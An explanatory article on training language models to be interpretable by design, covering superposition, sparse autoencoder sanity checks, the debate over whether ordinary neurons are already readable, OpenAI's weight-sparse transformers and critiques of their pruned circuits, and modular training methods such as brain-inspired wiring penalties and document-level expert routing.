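# Training AI models to be interpretable by design: weight sparsity, modularity and the cost debate

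## Why some researchers change the training instead of explaining the finished model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A large language model contains billions of numbers set by training rather than by programmers, and nobody can tell just by reading them why the model gives one answer rather than another. Most researchers in the field build tools to explain a model after it has been trained, an approach known as post hoc interpretability. A smaller group changes the training or the design of the network so that the model's internals are readable from the start. Such a model is called interpretable by design.

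Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two approaches by what happens when someone alters the readable part. In a model that is interpretable by design, that part is part of the computation, so altering it changes the output directly. A post hoc explanation is usually a separate approximation of the model, so it can differ from what the model actually computes, and there is good evidence that this happens. Researchers still dispute whether ordinary networks are too tangled for anyone to read directly, and the dispute intensified in October 2026.

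### What there is to read

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. This list passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds its result to it. Researchers call the list the residual stream, and layers use it to pass information to later layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which are grouped in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back.

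The weights are the multipliers in these sums, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the resulting values, which change with the input. In a dense model, the ordinary kind, almost all the weights are nonzero. During training, the network is shown text and its training loss is measured. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the actual next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower this loss, without favouring networks that people can understand.

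When researchers first looked at single neurons, they found many that responded to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous of these polysemantic neurons, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons.

Suppose, for example, that a network has two neurons and must represent three concepts: Paris, football and tax. The two activations mark a point on a plane, and the network can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Paris, (−½, √3/2) for football and (−½, −√3/2) for tax. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the products to get a reading. When only football is present, the football reading is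 1 and the other two are −½. Those stray values are interference, but they do no harm here because a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them. When football and tax occur together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the football and tax readings are each ½ instead of 1. When all three concepts are present, the activations cancel to zero.

Sharing neurons among concepts is useful if the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts in ordinary text. But it makes the network harder to interpret. If one neuron's activation rises for Paris and falls for both football and tax, someone watching only that neuron learns rather little.

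### What post hoc tools recover

If the superposition hypothesis is right, the natural remedy is to undo the superposition. To do this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector *x* into a list *z*, often 16 to 64 times as long and mostly zeros, then approximately rebuilds *x* by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero entry. Training the standard version minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then look at which texts activate each entry and label it accordingly, for example as "legal terminology". They call the labelled entries features.

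A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its data well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in the data. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The team then trained autoencoders on real language models with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on an automated measure of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

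The usual scores therefore cannot show whether trained autoencoders have found anything real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for other methods, including several popular ones that give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that tracked social emotions. If a method explains an untrained network as plausibly as a trained one, its explanations may reflect the method more than the network.

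That paper recommends better statistics, including routine comparison with randomised networks, and does not call for new kinds of training. Its warning also applies to models that are interpretable by design, since researchers examine those with some of the same methods.

### Shaping the training

There are broadly three ways to get a more readable network out of training. One is to add a penalty, so that the procedure minimises

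total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty is a number that grows with whatever makes the network hard to read, such as the size of its weights or the number of links between parts that should be separate. Penalties for modularity, the division of a network into parts with separate jobs, work like this. The method is flexible, but someone has to choose λ. Too small a value leaves the tangle in place and too large a value ruins the predictions. The most obvious penalty, a count of the nonzero weights, is also awkward to train on, because a count moves in jumps and gives the procedure no slope to follow. The usual substitute is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which has the side effect of shrinking the weights that the network needs.

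Another option is a hard limit, where the designer fixes the number of nonzero weights, written L0, and the training procedure sets all the others to exactly zero. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are trained this way. A designer can limit activations in the same way, so that only a few units are active on any input. The results for sparse autoencoders in the artificial-data experiment hint that the strictness of the limit matters. When all the true features were equally common, the one design that allowed a fixed number of active entries for every sample recovered 99.9% of them. A design that fixed only the average across a batch of samples closely matched 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the hard constraint, which left the training less room to find other solutions.

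The remaining approach is to build the structure into the architecture. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A concept bottleneck forces predictions to pass through variables labelled with human concepts. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a language model built around such labelled concepts. A strict bottleneck discards any information its concepts don't cover, so some designers add a side channel that carries unlabelled information around it. Gao and colleagues describe this as giving up some fidelity for capability.

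To test whether these changes to training make a model easier to interpret, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. One way to find a circuit is pruning, which means removing parts of the network until what remains can only just do the task. Ablation means switching off a unit by fixing its value, at zero or at its average, to see what changes. Both help test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. If a proposed circuit is faithful, the model should still perform the behaviour when everything else is off, and perform it worse when the circuit is off. This test can mislead when a network has redundant pathways. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the answer, ablating one changes nothing, even though the model was using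 it.

The interpretability tax is the drop in performance or efficiency that comes from making a model readable. There are two ways to measure it. The first is to compare the losses of a readable model and an ordinary model of the same size. The second is to calculate how much more compute the readable model needs to reach the same loss. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3%. A readable model whose loss is 6% higher then seems nearly as good as the ordinary one, but it needs about four times the compute to reach the same loss.

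*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes sceptics who think that quality and interpretability conflict by nature, so the best models will always be uninterpretable. Potts, a Stanford researcher, replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living organisms, and that AI systems should be easier to understand because people designed and built them.

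### Are ordinary networks tangled in the first place?

Accepting the drawbacks of training a model to be interpretable makes sense only if ordinary networks are hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata helped to popularise the view that they are, but has since changed his mind. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, he says the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both share. He also describes neurons in language models that come to respond to additional, related inputs during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would call it polysemantic.

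Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

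The last layer of InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron, originally had almost no readable neurons. After he retrained the network with more modern architectural features, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This counts against superposition as the cause of the unreadable neurons. It also shows that design choices can decide how readable a network is, as advocates of interpretability by design have argued, although engineers had adopted these changes for other reasons.

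Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company whose business is interpreting models, and it stands to gain if ordinary models turn out to be readable as they are. That is a reason to want measurements and outside checks, and both arrived in November. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer and for each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model that saw only the description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and his coauthors, Cammarata among them, concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

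The sparsity figures came from one model, so in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, from roughly 14,000 to 286,000. The share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which seems to favour Goodfire, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed for each token also rose in the three other dense families they tested, though by less (1.4-fold in Granite, where the range of sizes was much narrower). They add that Goodfire's test left untouched one expert that is active on every token. When they count that expert, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with under 8% for the 320.

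I.e. the answer depends on how much of the model one wants to read.

Far fewer neurons matter for a single behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, and that circuits of neurons were as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features. But accounting for everything behind a single token in a large model means explaining hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one has a sensible label. inneratom-ai measured only how many neurons matter, and its test of whether the labels are accurate is still to come.

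Other evidence on the labels is fairly favourable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether such results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. I think this is the right worry for safety, where unusual inputs matter most.

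 The objection has force for safety work in particular, because unusual inputs are where dangerous behaviour is likeliest to go unnoticed.

The original essay did not persuade several prominent researchers. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure contradicts Cammarata's 90% less than it seems to, because labeling each neuron does not explain how the neurons work together.

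The best evidence on that question comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic researchers published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2026. They trained a one-layer transformer, replaced its neurons with more readable features, and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other unit it could influence. These effects are called virtual weights because the network never stores them separately. They all pass through the same narrow residual stream. The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights.

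Some virtual weights were clearly harmful. After the token "IN", the largest direct virtual weight pushed the model towards "utions", a continuation that never occurs in its training data, so the weight made the prediction worse whenever it affected the output. Other parts of the network normally overrode it. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so size was a poor guide to which ones mattered. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the standard unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The helpful virtual weights that remained still outnumbered the original model's parameters.

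One tiny transformer cannot establish how large models are wired, and the researchers suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser picture. But their result shows that a network can have units people can name and still have connections that mislead anyone tracing how those units affect each other, a distinction that the argument over "clean" neurons tends to miss. Weight sparsity targets the connections directly by training the network to have very few of them.

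## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and the tests of their circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformer language models in which most weights were exactly zero, then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple behaviours. (The lead author, Leo Gao, is not the Gao of the 2026 survey on intrinsic interpretability.) With most weights at zero, each neuron has only a few connections, so it can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. Spreading one concept across many neurons uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere, so training should favour keeping each concept in one place.

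### Training with almost no connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. OpenAI trained them on Python code written by its larger models. It made about 10 billion tokens of this code especially simple and repetitive, hoping that circuits would show up even in small models. Another 25 billion tokens were closer to ordinary Python.

Each training step updates the weights as usual, then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix contains the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and only two are kept, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it becomes nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest in its matrix.

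Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. The network starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The team also limits activations, but much less strictly, allowing about 1 in 4 to be nonzero. One part of the network stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. People can already read such a table, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

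### Finding the circuit for a task

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with either ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues divide the network into nodes. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight joining two nodes. Each node gets a mask *m*, which is either 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and the pruned network replaces the node's activation *x* with

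*m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·x̄

where x̄ is the node's average activation over the training data. A removed node therefore still outputs something, but the same thing on every input. The pruning procedure then looks for the masks that minimise

task loss + *k* × number of nodes kept

where *k* sets how much weight to give to a small circuit. Like a count of nonzero weights, a mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope, so the procedure borrows that of a smooth S-shaped curve. The model's own weights don't change. At the end, the procedure adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

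The main measure of interpretability is the number of edges left in the circuit. Averaged across the tasks, circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and the gap was about as large at other target losses. When the team ran the test in reverse, fixing only the circuit's nodes at their averages and leaving the thousands of others alone, performance on the task collapsed. On these prompts, the circuit's few nodes were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task.

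### Three circuits read by hand

A small circuit may still be incomprehensible. Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. For the other 17 tasks, the evidence that the circuits can be understood is mostly their small size.

The clearest of the three circuits uses an attention head to close strings. The head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token so far. It then averages the values, giving most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query.

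Two neurons in the first layer supply the key and the value for an attention head much later in the network. The "quote detector", used as the key, is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. The "quote type classifier", used as the value, is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the current position. A positive result makes a double mark more likely, and a negative result makes a single mark more likely. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

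The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The team takes this as a sign that someone could have found the circuit from the weights alone, without starting from a task. One node in the circuit also keeps its meaning across all the training data. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. But the team picked that node as a good example and says others are less clean.

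The second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It starts with an attention channel that responds to opening brackets. One attention head has a query of almost zero, so it attends to all tokens about equally and writes the average of the channel's values to the residual stream. This average measures how deeply the list is nested. A second head applies a threshold, favouring two closing brackets only if the average is high enough.

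Averaging is a poor way to count because the result depends on the length of the text. If the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, two opening brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, but two in 200 average 0.01. If the model relies on this circuit, it should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Both the full and pruned models made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. The team could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

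These predictions are the best evidence in the paper that a circuit describes the model, because they concern inputs that were not used to find it. But the bracket circuit is much less tidy than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. The team also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate for the removal.

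In the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, the first attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues call this kind of circuit only partially interpretable.

### Does the pruned circuit match the model?

Pruning searches through a huge number of subnetworks for one that gives the right answers, so it could find one that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori found that this happens.

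Drori, then in Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained two-layer models on simple children's stories and pruned them on three tasks in English. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks that involved matching a pronoun to a name. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

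Drori then ran the pruning procedure on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Nothing in the stories would have taught a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

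Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. In one pruned circuit, a node was negative on female names, while in the full model the same node was positive on male names. Another node detected questions only after pruning. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head attended back to the name in the full model, but equally to every token after pruning. The pruned head still got the answer because its remaining values were close to zero on everything except names. The pruned circuit therefore doesn't show that the full model uses attention to find the name.

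The most worrying result is that a pruned circuit can generalise differently from the full model. Drori pruned the model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the pronoun to the first name, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree only when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced a circuit that followed the second rule and failed on nearly all the same-gender prompts.

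Part of the explanation may be a normalisation step near the end of the network, which rescales activations to a standard size. Removing most of the nodes makes the activations smaller, so this step magnifies whatever is left, and a few weak contributions can decide the answer. When Drori kept the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better in one model and worse in another.

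Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average values, while Drori set them to zero after finding that this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. A reply to Drori's post reports that averages generally give smaller circuits. Because the two studies treated removed nodes differently, OpenAI's circuits may not fail at the same rate as Drori's. Drori's criticism is also about the pruning, and it leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

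The 16-fold result depends on the pruning, however. It compares the smallest circuits that pruning can find in sparse and dense models, and a smaller circuit helps explain a model only if the model uses it. OpenAI's reverse test provides some evidence that it does, but the test would miss a node that matters to the full model for one reason and to the pruned circuit for another. The bracket predictions are stronger evidence because they were correct about the full model. A circuit following Drori's wrong rule would have failed that kind of test.

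Researchers have found the same problem with circuits in general. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to apparently minor choices in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same automated method had found for the same task. Even among these, the circuit with the better faithfulness score could perform worse on new prompts.

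### Stricter tests

Pruning that removes thousands of nodes together can remove nodes whose effects happen to cancel. Suppose node A adds 3 to the score for "him" and node B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, although removing either one alone would change the answer. To address this, one reply to Drori proposes keeping the chosen circuit and ablating different subsets of the other nodes, picked either at random or by an adversary that tries to make the loss as high as possible. A faithful circuit should still perform well in both cases. The adversary needs some restrictions, because otherwise it can break even a good circuit by exploiting noise. The reply recommends making it ablate the same nodes for a whole batch of inputs.

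Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, already use adversarial ablations to split the weights of a small language model into simpler parts. Their method is post hoc, and their work doesn't show how well OpenAI's circuits would hold up under such ablations. As a next step, Drori suggests building a better measure of faithfulness into the pruning and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

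Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes another demanding test, which changes a model's activations in ways that should make no difference if an explanation is correct. If the explanation treats a unit's activations on two inputs as meaning the same thing, the test swaps them. If it treats a unit as irrelevant, the test replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input chosen at random. For the string circuit, this would mean swapping the type classifier's value between two double-quoted strings, and replacing the activations of neurons outside the circuit with their activations on unrelated code. Using these random values is a harder test than using an average, because the average is the same every time.

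Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Some nodes carry information in the exact size of their activation, so values that share a label aren't always interchangeable. In early experiments, the team also found that random replacement was a much harder test to pass than replacement with averages. They defend using averages by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it. Drori's nonsense circuit makes that defence less convincing, even though it came from zero ablation, because pruning searches for the cases where an unnatural state helps. However, Drori thinks causal scrubbing may be too strict.

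### Explaining one weight at a time

In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the pruning problem by studying individual weights rather than circuits. They examined when each weight matters across ordinary text, without choosing a task first.

The method sets one weight to zero and finds the places in the text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short piece of Python that checks the current token and its neighbours. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

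Two scores test the rule. For recovery, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this undoes:

recovery = (L_off − L_rule) / (L_off − L_on)

Here L_on is the loss of the intact model, L_off the loss with the weight always off, and L_rule the loss with the weight on only where the rule applies. The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight on only where the rule does *not* apply. To pass, a rule needs a recovery of at least 75% and an inverse score of at most 25%, and it may apply to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes rules that would otherwise pass by applying to nearly every token. The "import" rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse score of 0%. A rule that applied to a random half of the text would score about 50% on both measures and fail.

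The researchers then tested the rules on text that the language model had not seen when writing them. On a single sample of new text, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, compared with 5–9% in the dense ones. A stricter criterion also required the result to hold up when they changed the sample:

| Model | Nonzero weights robustly interpretable |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
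| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The stricter criterion lowers every rate, but the dense models' rates fall most. This supports weight sparsity in a way OpenAI's circuit sizes cannot, because the test changes one weight in an otherwise intact model, so no procedure can assemble a new circuit. Drori's two models give the more informative comparison because both were trained on the same stories.

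The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to about 30 percentage points on the basic pass test, though the sparse models always did better. The results also depend on which tokens the rules can use. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back (the pass mark is 0.75). Even these rules can't express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person, so some weights may fail because the language of the rules is too limited.

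Even by the more generous count, most nonzero weights in the sparse models have no such explanation. A rule that passes the test describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. Redundancy can distort the results of this test too, because two weights that do the same job can both look unimportant.

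## Training for modules, sparse attention and sparse activations

OpenAI limits the number of connections in its weight-sparse transformers. Other training methods control where the connections run, which parts of the network handle which text, or how many units are active at once. The oldest of these methods aim for modularity, because a researcher can study a network one part at a time if little information passes between the parts.

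### Early penalties on wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a web of neurons in which each link is as strong as the absolute value of its weight. They sorted the neurons into 12 clusters and scored the division with a measure called the normalised cut:

n-cut = sum over clusters of (weight of links leaving the cluster ÷ total weight of links at its neurons)

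If the links at a cluster's neurons add up to 10 and the links leading out of the cluster add up to 2, the cluster contributes 0.2 to the total. A low total means that the network divides into nearly separate clusters, a property the researchers call clusterability.

Finding the best clusters is a hard search problem, so the training penalty instead uses a set of numbers computed from the weights (the eigenvalues of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian). These numbers are small when the network divides easily into clusters, and they change smoothly as the weights change. Filan and colleagues penalised three of them while training a small network to read handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

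Averaged over ten networks, the penalty lowered the normalised cut from 10.0 to 8.9 and left accuracy about the same (95.9% with it, 95.7% without). When most of the weights were also pruned, the penalty lowered the cut from 7.1 to 5.5, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

The unpruned result looks weaker when compared with shuffled networks. When the team shuffled the weights within each layer of the penalised networks, the average cut fell from 8.9 to 8.1, so the penalty seems to have changed the sizes of the weights more than it arranged them into clusters. The pruned networks did better, with seven of the ten penalised ones beating all 50 of their shuffled copies, compared with four of the ten trained without the penalty. The team could not produce clusters in convolutional networks, a common design for images. The measure also uses only the weights, so a well-separated cluster could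 still do several unrelated jobs.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, borrowed an idea from brains, where long connections cost energy and space. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position on a plane and charges each connection for its length:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ *d*|*w*|

Here *w* is the connection's weight and *d* is its length, which is the horizontal distance between the two neurons plus the vertical distance between their layers. (The full version adds a similar charge for each neuron's bias, a constant added to its weighted sum.)

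In an example with four neurons, A and B are in one layer and C and D are in the next, 0.5 above. A and C are at horizontal position 0, and B and D are at position 2. A connects to C with a weight of 0.2 and to D with a weight of 0.8. The connection to C has length 0.5, so its penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The connection to D has length 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so its penalty is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0. The total is 2.1, which adds 0.021 to the loss if λ is 0.01.

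Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the long connection, but that may make the predictions worse. So every 200 steps, the procedure also tries swapping neurons within a layer. If C and D swap places and keep their connections, the network still computes exactly the same function, but the strong connection becomes the short one and the total falls to 2.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

Liu and colleagues tried this on mathematical formulas, a toy classification problem, modular addition, permutations, images of digits and a two-layer transformer that had to work out a slope from one example. A network trained on two formulas with no shared inputs split into two separate halves. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on the digits. Error on the formulas rose, in one case about elevenfold, but remained small. Most experiments took minutes on a laptop processor,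 and the team left open whether the method would work on large language models.

Even in these small networks, identifying the modules was not enough to explain how they worked. The network for modular addition formed three modules, which the team interpreted as something like voters in a majority vote. But removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, and a vote among three reliable voters should still give the right answer without one of them.

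*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether such modules help software find circuits, again in a network that reads digits. To find neurons that detect circles, the software runs the network on a 3, copies in activations from a run on an 8, and keeps the neurons whose activations bring the output closest to that for the 8. The resulting circuit matched the full network best after modular training, with a gap of 1.3 between their outputs, compared with 8.9 for the dense network and 2.3 for a network trained with a plain penalty on the sizes of its weights.

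On a second task, detecting straight lines, the plain penalty did about as well as modular training (1.4 and 1.3, within the margin of error). This suggests that much of the benefit came from having fewer strong weights rather than from the neurons' positions. Nainani also reports that circuit discovery took about 2% less time than on the dense network, but swapping neurons raised memory use during training by about half. Nainani warns that the neurons in such a compressed network may still be polysemantic.

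Anthropic had already tried to reduce polysemanticity in 2022 with the softmax linear unit, an activation function that lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer. More neurons looked interpretable as a result. But as Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note in *Sparse Transformer*, Anthropic's researchers cautioned that lower activity can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them.

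### Experts that share a subject

A mixture-of-experts model already has separate parts, but they don't usually correspond to subjects. The router selects experts separately for each token, so one page of text can use nearly all of them. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changed this by restricting the router to the same pool of experts for every token in a document.

EMO trains a model with 128 experts in each layer. One is always active, and a component called the router scores the others for each token. During training, EMO averages these scores over the whole document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as the document's pool, without using topic labels. Each token can then use only experts from that pool. With a pool of 32, for example, every token in a recipe draws on the same 32 experts, while a legal judgment may draw on a different 32. EMO varies the pool size at random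 between documents, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly at others.

The restriction conflicts with the penalty that mixtures of experts normally use to spread tokens evenly across the experts. When calculated over only a few documents, this penalty pushes each document's tokens toward different experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many documents, so that different documents could use different experts while the overall load stayed even.

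EMO has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active on each token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. It did slightly worse than a standard mixture of experts with the same design and data on four of five sets of tests, by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as matching in performance. On the fifth, a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, EMO did 0.4 points better.

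EMO's advantage appears when experts are removed. For each subject in the exam, the team used a few example questions to choose the most relevant experts and discarded the rest. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5% left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. These averages exclude a miscellaneous category, on which EMO's reduced versions did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. The team regards this as a natural result of modularity, since miscellaneous questions need experts from many groups.

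Adding the restriction late in training gives some of the benefit. A standard model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion with the restriction. With 32 experts, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO.

To see what the groups had in common, Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by the experts the router favoured for them. The standard model's clusters had labels such as "prepositions" and "proper names", while EMO's had labels such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". The early layers showed little division by subject.

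The name of a group of experts describes when the model uses them, but not what they compute. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for mismatches, such as a maths answer that relies heavily on experts for creative writing. This might catch some odd behaviour, but it would miss a harmful calculation about medicine if the model used its medical experts for it.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied what individual experts do in ordinary mixture-of-experts models. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had contributed strongly, along with the words the expert made more likely, and asked for a one-sentence label. A second model then used the label to try to distinguish passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1.

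Most of the labels describe narrow jobs rather than broad subjects. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completes abbreviations from the rules of role-playing games, and a third continues lists of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues found a few broader experts, such as one for legal and patent documents, but concluded that experts mainly specialize in small tasks.

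One piece of their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They divided the vocabulary into groups and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. But merging groups averages out differences between words, so using fewer groups tends to give a smaller difference whatever the experts do.

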